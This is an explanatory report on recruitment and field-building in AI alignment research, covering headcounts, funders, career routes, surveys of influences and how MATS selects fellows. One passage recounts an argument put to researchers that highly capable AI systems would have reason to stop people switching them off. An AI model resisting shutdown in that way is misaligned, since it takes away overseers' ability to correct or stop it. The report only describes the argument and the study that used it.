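# Recruitment and field-building in AI alignment research

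## What is field-building, and how large is the alignment field?

Field-building is deliberate work to enlarge or improve a research field by recruiting, teaching, funding and connecting people. AI alignment research owes much of its present size to this work. In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI, and by 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Some joined because of public interest in AI, and others because organisers recruited them, wrote courses for them and found donors to pay them.

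Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people in charge of them. Much of it concerns training methods. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more like the highly rated ones. Developers use this method on most leading models, but it depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* includes a warning that the method might break down once models become more capable than the people rating them. In debate, one proposed remedy, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question so that a person who couldn't answer it alone can still tell which system is being truthful. Other alignment researchers study the inner workings of neural networks or design tests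 that might expose a dangerous model.

AI safety is the wider field, which includes alignment research as well as work on policy, security and misuse. A lawyer who drafts liability rules for AI developers works in AI safety but does no alignment research. The same is true of an engineer who protects a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Some writers don't distinguish between the two terms. In published headcounts, the closest category to alignment research is "technical AI safety", which is somewhat broader.

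Field-builders write curricula and teach them in online seminars, match students with mentors, manage researchers or run events. Many work on fellowships, which are funded, months-long programmes in which newcomers do research under a mentor. MATS, a leading fellowship, began as a part-time project run by Stanford students.

The counterfactual effect of any such programme, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, is hard to know. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. Many of those would have joined without the courses. 80,000 Hours supposes that the courses made each of them around 10% more likely to join, in which case about 910 of the 1,000 would have joined anyway and the other 90 or so joined because of BlueDot. But the 10% is an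 illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. The same calculation gives about 330 careers at 50% and ten at 1%.

### Who employs and pays the researchers

Alignment researchers work at frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), nonprofits, university groups and a few government institutes. The labs and governments pay their own staff. The British government is a large employer by the field's standards. When Stephen McAleese listed the field's organisations in 2025, he put 50 technical staff at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. University groups are mostly small, often a single professor with a handful of students and assistants.

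Nonprofits depend on grants, sometimes on a single one. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, runs on $36 million from Coefficient Giving. This funder was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Its main backers are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through their foundation Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving (2025) says it has supported AI safety since 2015, seven years before ChatGPT was released.

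No other donor is nearly as large. The figures below are from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which Manifund, a small grant-making platform, keeps up to date. Many are Manifund's best guesses.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
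| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |

Including the smaller funders on Manifund's list, Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70% of the 2025 money and should supply a little over half in 2026. Both shares are rough because some grants appear twice, when one funder passes money through another, and because Coefficient's billion is its budget for catastrophic risks in general. Some of the listed funders also share donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund long distributed the money of another technology investor, Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz provided $29 million of the $63 million in its main 2026 round.

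AI companies themselves are the new source of funding. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI. Anthropic and OpenAI are also among the backers of the Alignment Project, a research fund of over £27 million at the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's stock market debut in the autumn of 2026 could bring in far more. Its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price (KSL, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). It is unclear how much of this will go to AI safety, since charities for global health and animal welfare are seeking donations from the same people, and many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares before spring 2027. The Astralis Foundation, a British funder with a Swedish sister body, accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees.

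### How many people work in the field

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers. People usually quote McAleese's headcounts, as 80,000 Hours does. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full time or several part-timers whose hours add up to one full-time job.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 26% |
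| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The last column gives the constant yearly growth rate that would take the first figure to the second in three years. The total, for example, grew from 400 to 1,100, a factor of 2.75. The cube root of 2.75 is about 1.40, which means growth of about 40% a year.

For the 2025 count, McAleese searched the web for organisations, with help from an AI research tool, and found about 70 technical and 45 non-technical ones. He then looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn profile and published work, and made what he describes as an intuitive guess at the number of people. The big labs have no team page to count from, so he estimated their numbers from research agendas and papers.

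Readers of the count soon found mistakes. McAleese had listed Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one row and 40 in the other. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10, and another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people. But a researcher at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge said that perhaps only a quarter of the 25 people McAleese had counted there worked on the relevant questions. Corrections like these partly cancel out and change the total by a few per cent.

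The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. McAleese set out to count researchers in 2022, but his 2025 non-technical list also includes regulators and campaigners, such as the European AI Office (50 people) and the protest group Pause AI (20). Much of the 71% growth therefore comes from a wider definition. He also keeps finding organisations that already existed when he made his earlier count. In 2022 he estimated that there had been under 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in 2025 he revised that to over 100. One commenter reasoned that if this pattern continues, the 2025 figure is also too low, by a third to a half.

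McAleese's curve for technical staff, fitted to the years since 2010, rises by 21% a year. That is probably too slow, because he assumed that every organisation had its present staff in every year since its founding. He therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The curve shows about 50 people in 2015, but a commenter who was around then remembered at most 30 in the whole field, and McAleese agreed that his number was too high. Growth of between 20% and 30% a year is a fair estimate for technical work. The 80,000 Hours guide reports that the field grew by 3,000% in eight years, or about 54% a year, but that figure compares McAleese's total for 2025 with someone else's estimate for 2017.

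### The researchers whom the count leaves out

The same member of the Berkeley group raised a more serious objection, which was that McAleese had counted only the people at AI safety organisations, while a good deal of safety research happens elsewhere. McAleese accepted the point.

This method undercounts university researchers the most. A nonprofit with "alignment" in its mission statement is easy to find, and all its researchers are counted, but a professor is counted only if the person making the list already thinks of the group as a safety group. About 130 of McAleese's 600 technical FTEs are in university groups, nearly all of them American or British. The list omits most Chinese institutes, including some with "safety" in their names. It also omits doctoral students in ordinary machine-learning laboratories who spend three years on how to make models robust against manipulation, and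 language-model researchers who spend half the week on alignment methods, even though FTEs can count part-time work.

An estimate from the previous round shows how much this matters. *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?* (Hilton, 2023) estimated the technical headcount in three ways. A public database of organisations and their staff gave a mean of 196 FTEs. McAleese's 2022 list, slightly recut, gave 267. The third method started from the share of academic computer science relevant to the problem and gave 580, with a 90% interval from 125 to 1,848. Counting academics this way at least doubled the estimate and made it much less certain.

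Hilton took the geometric mean of the three estimates, added people in governance and strategy, and estimated that the whole field had about 400 people, with a range of 200 to 1,000. This matches McAleese's figure of 400 for 2022, but the two are not independent because McAleese's list was one of Hilton's three inputs.

Paper counts also suggest that the field is larger than the organisational lists show. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports that researchers at Georgetown University found about 30,000 papers on AI safety over five years, or about 2% of all AI research. That is about 6,000 papers a year, from a period when the lists held a few hundred people at most. The Georgetown team used a broad definition of safety that includes problems such as bias, so most of the people who wrote these papers are not alignment researchers in the sense used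 here, but even a tenth of them would be a large addition to the lists.

### Is there a count for 2026?

Nobody has published a full count of the alignment field. 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a forecaster but has not released them, according to its co-founder, Benjamin Todd. He is confident that the number of people working on misalignment is in the thousands, not the tens of thousands. 80,000 Hours also thinks that 1,100 is too low, and that a few thousand people work on major AI risks of all kinds.

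The only new count covers just four companies. In March 2026 the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn, company websites and news reports for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 among more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%, including 119 at Anthropic, according to *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a Bloomberg column reprinted in Mint. McAleese's figure for technical safety staff at the first three of these labs was 85 a few months earlier. Hiring may explain part of the gap, but Glass.ai also used a broader definition that included people working on security and on protecting users' mental health, as well as fellows on temporary contracts. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low but declined to provide better ones.

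Two figures on training are also hard to reconcile with a field of 1,100 people. If nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni hold full-time jobs in AI safety, then nine in ten of the people McAleese counted would have taken a course from a single provider, which is hard to believe. Either BlueDot defines such jobs loosely or McAleese's total is much too small, and probably both are true. Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations, estimate that fellowships will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, more than three times McAleese's technical headcount for 2025. Some people do two fellowships and some never find a post afterwards, but programmes on this scale would be odd if the field had only 600 technical jobs.

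A reasonable guess for late 2026, if recent growth has held, is about 1,500 people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and a few thousand when university researchers and less visible lab staff are included. In a field this small, it matters how each person got in, and whether the courses and fellowships brought in anyone who would otherwise have stayed away. The first few dozen people also chose problems and habits of argument that later arrivals inherited, and how much of their influence remains is an open question. Nearly half of the people in McAleese's count do something other than technical research. Some of them campaign for laws on AI, and it is unclear whether such movements need the researchers or can grow without them.

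## How do people come to work on alignment?

The first alignment researchers mostly found the subject online. Justin Shovelain came across it around 2003 on SL4, a mailing list where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and others discussed superhuman machines. Shovelain chose university courses that would help him reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. He then started a doctorate, but dropped it after contacting Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) and joining its fellows programme. His story is one of eleven in *How to become an AI safety researcher* (2022), a set of interviews about how researchers entered the field. People now also enter through books, career advice, student groups and ordinary job advertisements.

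### Forums, a book and career advice

From the late 2000s, the main meeting place was LessWrong, the website of the rationalist community, whose members try to reason more accurately and share an interest in AI. Some readers found it through fiction. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, read Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* at 14, which led him to LessWrong. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (Bergal, 2026) collects his account and others from people in the field.

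Online, these readers found an argument that machines more intelligent than people might pursue goals nobody intended, and a few people who took it seriously. Others came for the intellectual puzzle. John Wentworth spent five years as a data scientist while thinking privately about what makes something an agent. In 2018 he left his job, noticed that a new series of alignment essays resembled his own work, and went to MIRI's summer fellowship.

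*Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, brought the argument to people who didn't read forums. Three of the eleven researchers interviewed in 2022 named it as a major influence on their decision. Alex Turner read it in 2017, during a doctorate in AI, and changed his research topic and supervisor. Marius Hobbhahn, who later founded the testing organisation Apollo Research, got a copy from someone in his first week at university.

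Three of the eleven also named 80,000 Hours. The nonprofit came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good, and it presented alignment as a career decision. In its 2023 advice, 80,000 Hours gave the small size of the field, then about 300 technical researchers, as a reason to join it. It also said that many jobs did not require a doctorate and that some very talented people had moved over from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Pay, it said, was often comparable to that of software engineers in the San Francisco area, who earned a median of $222,000 in 2020. Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (October 2023)* recorded a grant of $2.4 million for the group's marketing and advertising.

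80,000 Hours also advises people individually. Nanda expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was "kind of weird and vague". In a call during his second year at Cambridge, an adviser persuaded him that he didn't need to be sure about a lifelong career before trying AI safety work, and put him in touch with people in the field.

### University groups and courses

Student groups made it much easier to meet such people. When Gabriel Wu arrived at Harvard, seven to ten people met weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk, but there was no formal AI safety club. Wu joined them, attended a workshop and a research bootcamp, later ran the Harvard AI Safety Team and now works on alignment at OpenAI. He credits the older students who kept telling him to apply for things. Adam Kaufman joined the Harvard group's reading course and made most of his close friends there. At a retreat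 he talked with Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, and he thinks that conversation probably got him his current job there.

These students read much the same arguments as those on LessWrong, but the groups also gave them friends who planned to act on the arguments and a series of small next steps. Ryan Kidd, who now directs the MATS fellowship, helped run the effective altruism group at the University of Queensland while doing a physics doctorate. He moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter, and then to AI after reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk. He took the first AI Safety Fundamentals course, applied unsuccessfully to two research institutes, and got into the pilot round of MATS.

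Bergal chose people with impressive careers and admits to some cherry-picking. Her team at Coefficient Giving also funds many of the programmes these people praise. Their accounts show how recruitment can work but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

### What surveys of career influences found

Coefficient Giving ran two larger surveys under its old name, Open Philanthropy. For the first, in late 2020, it invited about 200 people whom staff and advisers thought likely to do an unusual amount of good. Most were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to improve the far future, so the sample extended well beyond alignment researchers. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that they gave about 40% of the credit for the largest influences on them to organisations, 30% to particular people they had dealt with, 15% to books and other content, and 10% to groups and discussion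 platforms. Rose thinks most of these influences dated from 2015 to 2018.

In 2023 the funder asked 329 people to list the four things that had mattered most to their careers, without suggesting answers. These are some of the results Bergal published.

| Influence | Respondents naming it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
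| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

The low figure for MATS mainly reflects timing. The survey captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when the fellowship was new and small.

Both surveys have a sampling problem. The funder found some of the 2023 respondents through the organisations it wanted to assess, and people who meet a survey through their old university group are likely to mention that group. Respondents also knew who was asking, which may have brought programmes funded by Open Philanthropy to mind. The choice of sample matters a lot. When 80,000 Hours surveyed its own users in 2022, 61% called it the most influential resource for their careers, but in the funder's survey a year later, only 20% put it anywhere in their top four.

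Respondents also had to reconstruct from memory decisions that often took years, and a retreat or a phone call is easier to remember than a gradual change of mind. People who stayed in the field may see more purpose in their path than there was. Almost no respondents had tried alignment and left, or been put off by their first meeting. Rose warns that the 2020 data consist mainly of success stories, and the 2022 interviews have the same problem.

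The surveys are also out of date on the role of effective altruism. All eleven researchers interviewed in 2022 knew effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one. Bergal's impression is that many more people came to AI safety through effective altruism before 2023, and that newcomers now more often find the subject directly. This is plausible, since ChatGPT and its successors gave many more people a reason to think about AI, but Bergal gives no figures.

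### What persuades machine-learning researchers?

These routes missed most of the people already building AI. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, which makes the sample much more representative than those in the career surveys. Only about 40% had heard of AI alignment.

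*Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates put two arguments to the researchers: that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have a reason to stop people from switching them off. The researchers were divided on both. Some expected normal AI development to solve the problem, some trusted testing to catch it, and others thought designers wouldn't give a system such a goal.

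About half of the people Gates interviewed reported five or six months later that the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 15% had done anything new at work as a result. Thirteen of the 55 people with a recorded answer were potentially interested in alignment research, and nearly all of them wanted to learn more first, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. That share is probably too high for the whole sample, because Gates tended not to ask people who had already rejected the arguments. The study had no comparison group, so some of the reported changes might have happened without an interview.

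Hobbhahn had more than 100 conversations with academics while he was a doctoral student in Germany. At first he tried to convince them that AI safety mattered, but he later found that the conversations went better when he only explained why some people thought so. Talk of extinction made listeners suspicious, but they were curious about technical problems, such as the difficulty of seeing why a neural network gives a particular answer. They read papers but tended to ignore blog posts. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* (2022) draws on Hobbhahn's and Gates's work and recommends explaining rather than convincing, being open to criticism, and using existing research papers.

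The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody randomly assigned researchers to hear an explanation or a sales pitch. Hobbhahn also gained experience and standing over the same years, and AI models improved, so his later conversations would probably have gone better anyway. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) notes that the researchers Gates interviewed also preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers, which gives some independent support to one part of the advice.

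Academics who agreed that alignment mattered seldom switched to working on it. They need publications, and Hobbhahn found that many would rather describe their existing topic as safety research than take up a new one. He had more success suggesting a problem close to their own, such as how to choose the rewards for someone who already trained systems with rewards.

Younger researchers were easier to interest. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which the same analysis re-examined, people with at most five years' experience saw greater risks in human-level AI than their seniors did, as did people who had thought about the subject a lot. The second result doesn't show that thinking about AI makes people worried, since worried people have more reason to think about it. Even after ChatGPT, the 2025 survey of AI experts found that many still knew little about the core concepts of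 AI safety.

### Does outreach reward belief over understanding?

Student groups often judge themselves by how many members go on to work in AI safety. Critics inside the field have complained that this gives organisers little reason to discuss the weak points of their case. An organiser may, for example, quote the share of researchers who fear a catastrophe but leave out how widely experts disagree. Many organisers are not experts in machine learning, and their members may skim the readings, defer to the discussion leader and come away with conclusions they cannot defend. Members who become researchers without understanding the danger are likely to work on the wrong solution.

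*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an academic critique, examines forums and career advising as one of four places where the AI safety community forms its beliefs, along with forecasting, research and prize competitions. It argues that moral conviction and claims to knowledge have fused in this community. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is milder, arguing that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, researchers avoided academia's problems but may have lost some of its strengths.

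80,000 Hours answers that outreach usually just prompts people to think harder about their careers, and that they tend to notice advice that doesn't suit them. It also thinks one bad introduction rarely puts anyone off for good, though it concedes that people who stay away are hard to survey. This addresses the worry about bad career advice better than the worry about bad reasoning, because a student can easily discover that a job is unpleasant without discovering a gap in the argument that led to it.

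The better reply is that doing research tests people's ideas. After his call with 80,000 Hours, Nanda did three internships in a year. He describes the first, in theory, as "kind of useless" in its impact and the last as a bit of a mess, but they gave him a realistic picture of the work before he took a job at Anthropic. People can also do useful research without a settled view on extinction. For example, an engineer can build a good test for deceptive behaviour while doubting that deception will end in catastrophe. Neither point helps students who have joined a reading group but haven't done any research yet. For them, the critics suggest that groups read the texts during the meeting, ask members to argue the opposing side, and stop treating persuasion as the goal.

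### Why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton helped invent the methods behind modern AI, and both publicly expressed alarm about it in 2023. They were very different from the typical recruit. Of the academics Hobbhahn had met, professors were the most dismissive, although he spoke to only a few of them.

In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio recalls reading *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book on the control of AI, before its publication in 2019. He followed its reasoning but went on with his work because human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel threatening.

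When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, apparently without any fundamentally new design. Bengio had been working on that problem and had expected it to take far longer. He cut his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. According to TIME's *Yoshua Bengio*, he took all winter and much of the spring to accept the implications, because he had to ask whether his life's work might do great harm. He also writes that thoughts of his grandson, then 20 months old, made the danger impossible to dismiss.

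Hinton, too, changed his mind about a technical question. He had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. In The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the 'godfather of AI,' on the dangers that lie ahead*, he says he was shocked when PaLM, a Google language model, explained why a joke was funny, and he concluded that this "might just be a much better form of intelligence". His main reason was that digital models can share what they learn. Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports a May 2023 talk in which Hinton pointed out that many copies of a model can run on different machines, and whatever one copy learns, all the others know. People have to teach one another slowly. Hinton left Google that month, partly because of his age and partly because of this change of view.

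A book and a circle of friends were enough to bring many of the students to alignment, years before any AI system could hold a conversation. Changing direction also required little of them, perhaps a different internship or a new thesis topic. Bengio had an argument for doing so too, but for years it didn't change his work. He and Hinton changed direction when machines did things that they, as experts, had thought were far off. Neither credits a course, a career adviser or a student group for the change.

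However, better AI systems did not convince everyone. Bengio wrote his essay partly because he was puzzled that colleagues who had seen the same progress still disagreed with him. He suspects psychological biases on both sides, including his own. Two of the most famous people in the field are also poor evidence of how the average professor comes to change research direction.

### Jobs at labs and in government

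The newest route into alignment research looks much more like ordinary recruitment. In 2023, 80,000 Hours already pointed to student internships at Google DeepMind and a six-month residency at OpenAI. By 2026, labs were advertising fellowships for outsiders. Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026* describes a four-month programme at Anthropic that is open to people without a conventional AI background. It pays $3,850 a week in the United States, a rate of about $200,000 a year, plus roughly $15,000 a month for computing.

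OpenAI's first external AI safety research fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027. It accepts social scientists and security specialists as well as computer scientists and requires no particular degree, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). OpenAI selects fellows for research ability, technical judgement and the capacity to get things done. Anthropic has since added a paid residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, according to Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

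Governments also hire alignment researchers. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is already one of the field's largest technical employers. It's unclear how many of its researchers came from outside the older networks.

Good pay and a recognised employer remove much of the risk that early recruits took. Hobbhahn worried about money and a stable career until a personal grant in 2022 ended those worries. An engineer who joins a lab's safety team today has less of that worry and doesn't need to have read Bostrom. The same conditions will attract some people who mainly want to work at a leading AI company, and the older surveys of idealistic career choices contain no information about them.

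### Did September 2026 change who applies?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). The next day, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI 185 Preference Cascade* (2026) that people were already becoming more willing to admit they thought AI might kill everyone, and that the resignation had sharply accelerated this trend.

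Someone who first became interested in alignment in September would find few places before 2027, except in programmes with rolling admission such as Anthropic's. Most programmes under way by then had already chosen their participants. MATS closed applications for its autumn cohort on 7 June, and OpenAI closed applications for its programme on 3 May. Larkin noted that many winter programmes had also closed by October.

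None of these programmes has published application numbers for the months since. Even before the surge, one round of a policy fellowship at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy drew thousands of applications, according to 80,000 Hours. If applications rise in 2027, they could still come from the same kinds of students as before. To find out whether the surge brought in different people, programmes would have to ask applicants about their previous work and when they first took an interest in AI safety.

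## How do fellowships and courses select and train newcomers?

Someone new to alignment can go from a first course to a research job through a series of programmes, most of them more selective than the one before. For example, a software engineer with a full-time job and no research experience might begin with a part-time online course from BlueDot Impact. Its autumn 2026 courses covered strategy for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) and the governance of frontier AI. Larkin's directory, which includes only free or funded programmes, lists both.

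The next step is engineering practice. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs a four-to-five-week course in London for engineers moving into alignment work. Applicants need to know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA pays for travel, visas, accommodation and meals, and publishes its whole curriculum online so that people who don't get a place can work through it alone.

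The engineer could then join a part-time project to try research without giving up a job. SPAR matches participants with mentors who supervise them remotely, and AI Safety Camp recruits teams to work on projects. Larkin cites a May 2026 estimate that part-time remote programmes accept about 20% of applicants. Selective full-time fellowships accept 3–10%, and Anthropic's accepts about 1.6%.

Newcomers don't have to take these steps in order. MATS admits undergraduates, doctoral students, engineers and policy officials, and doesn't require experience in AI safety. But it recommends that applicants use SPAR to gain research experience and ARENA to build technical skills, and it favors people who already have both.

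### What does a full-time fellowship offer?

The main fellowships last between ten weeks and five months. These are the terms of five of them.

| Fellowship | Length | Place | Support for fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge | Stipend, meals, transport, visas |
| MATS | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London | $19,200, housing, travel, weekday meals |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | £15,000, food, travel support |
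| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Various | $3,850 a week in the United States |
| Astra | 5 months | Berkeley | $8,400 a month |

The MATS stipend is for the winter 2027 cohort, while summer 2026 fellows received $15,000. Even the higher figure is a pay cut for many engineers. Someone earning $222,000 a year, the San Francisco median that 80,000 Hours quoted, would give up about $51,000 in salary over twelve weeks. Free housing makes up part of the difference.

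Fellows learn mostly by doing supervised research. At MATS, a fellow settles on a project with a mentor in the first weeks, writes a research plan and presents the results at a symposium. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Most also have a weekly meeting with a research manager, who helps when a project stalls. MATS also offers workshops and seminars. LASR Labs instead puts fellows in small teams that take one project from idea to publication. In a 2025 survey, MATS alumni credited the programme with better research skills about as often as with a stronger CV.

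After the twelve-week programme, about three-quarters of MATS fellows stay for a funded extension of six to twelve months. MATS (2026), in a post for prospective applicants, says it decides on extensions using mentors' endorsements and a review in which the reviewers don't know whose work they are reading. It accepts about 80% of the fellows who apply for one. Afterwards, fellows look for jobs, start organisations or apply for further research posts such as the MATS Residency, which takes up to 30 people a year for 6 to 24 months at salaries of $155,000 to $285,000.

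### Why are there so few places?

MATS's summer 2026 cohort was its largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. A research mentor can take on far fewer people than a lecturer, who can teach two hundred students at once, because the mentor has to know each project well enough to notice a flawed experiment or suggest a better question. By default, Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of when people can trust AI systems, meets each fellow for an hour a week and also holds a two-hour group meeting. At the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit in Berkeley, two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual.

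Mentoring 120 fellows for twelve weeks takes 1,440 hours at one hour per fellow per week, or 4,320 hours at three. Most of those hours come from experienced researchers who could have spent them on their own work. The field has perhaps a few hundred such people, so the demand on their time limits how fast fellowships can grow.

Plenty of researchers are willing to mentor. *MATS mentor selection* reports that 87 people applied to be mentors for winter 2024–25 and asked for 223 fellows in total, when MATS expected to take only 80. MATS chose among the applicants using expert opinions on which research directions were most promising, which also influenced what newcomers could work on. MATS was therefore short of money for places and of mentors whose research it and its advisers rated highly. It has since added an autumn cohort to its summer and winter ones, which creates more places but also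 requires more mentoring each year.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

*MATS fellow selection* (MATS, 2026), a set of 31 short analyses of internal data dated 10 May 2026, describes MATS's admissions in unusual detail. It names no author. It mentions a Sanyu, presumably Sanyu Rajakumar, who runs the application process according to MATS's staff page, but nothing confirms that he wrote it. Its technical notes cite a type of file used to instruct Anthropic's coding agent, so an AI system probably did part of the work. The written conclusions sometimes contradict the tables next to them, in which case the tables are more reliable.

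Most of the 31 parts have a question as their title. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these figures.

| Step | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or similar attention | 519 | 23.6% |
| Got onto at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
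| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Of the 804 people who advanced to the mentors, 638 came from the empirical track, which is for people who run experiments on AI models. The figure of about 600 given elsewhere in the analysis covers only that track.

In the first stage, applicants described their background and motivation and chose one or more tracks, which took most people one or two hours. A language model then rejected those who clearly fell below a minimum standard, about a tenth of the total. It also rated how well each applicant suited particular mentor streams. A stream is the project area of one mentor, or a few who work together, and fellows join a stream rather than MATS in general.

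In the second stage, a language model graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and MATS combined the grades into a single score. This stage removed about 60% of those who had passed the first screen. Together, the two stages eliminated nearly two-thirds of all applicants before the mentors' review, mostly because of the language model's grades.

The remaining applicants could apply to as many streams as they liked. Mentors read the applications, often set a test or held an interview, and ranked the people they wanted. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 ranked applicants on a waiting list. Of the 108 people who accepted, 40 joined their first-choice stream and 66 joined one of their top three, according to *Stream–applicant matching*.

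Applicants also used language models, which MATS now forbids unless a form or test explicitly allows it. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that an AI-text detector flagged at least one answer from 37% of the 2,104 applicants it could check. Mentors later ranked 5% of applicants whose answer about how they hoped to reduce AI risk was flagged, compared with 10% of those whose answer looked human-written. Such detectors make mistakes, and people with weak applications may have been more likely to ask an AI for help.

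### How much does a distant background cost?

The score for empirical applicants has three parts.

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance depends on how closely an applicant's experience matches the streams. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

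Suppose an applicant scores 7 out of 10 for research skills, 8 for machine-learning engineering, 6 for software engineering, 5 for mathematics and 6 for soft skills. MATS uses a scale of 0 to 4, but the formula works the same way on a scale of 0 to 10, which is easier to follow. Technical execution is 4.0 + 1.8 + 1.0 = 6.8, which adds 0.35 × 6.8 = 2.38 to the overall score. Soft skills add 0.15 × 6 = 0.90. Research skills add 3.5 before the relevance multiplier.

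| Experience | Research | Technical | Soft skills | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 3.50 | 2.38 | 0.90 | 6.78 |
| Adjacent | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.90 | 6.26 |
| Distant | 2.10 | 2.38 | 0.90 | 5.38 |

A distant background lowers this applicant's score by 1.40 points, about a fifth of the total. Even a perfect 10 for research would bring the score up to only 6.28, half a point below someone with direct experience and a 7 for research. An applicant with an adjacent background would need a research score of about 8.2 to catch up. For a strong physicist or biologist, a project closer to alignment would therefore raise the score more than another good paper in their old field, which is one reason to do a part-time programme first.

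MATS chose the weights in its composite score by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* calculated which weights would have best predicted mentors' rankings among 480 applicants. Mathematics would have risen from 7% of the score to 23%, and machine-learning engineering would have fallen from 17.5% to zero, but the predictions would have improved only slightly. A randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked would outscore a randomly chosen unranked applicant 67% of the time with the actual weights and 71% with the best-fitting weights.

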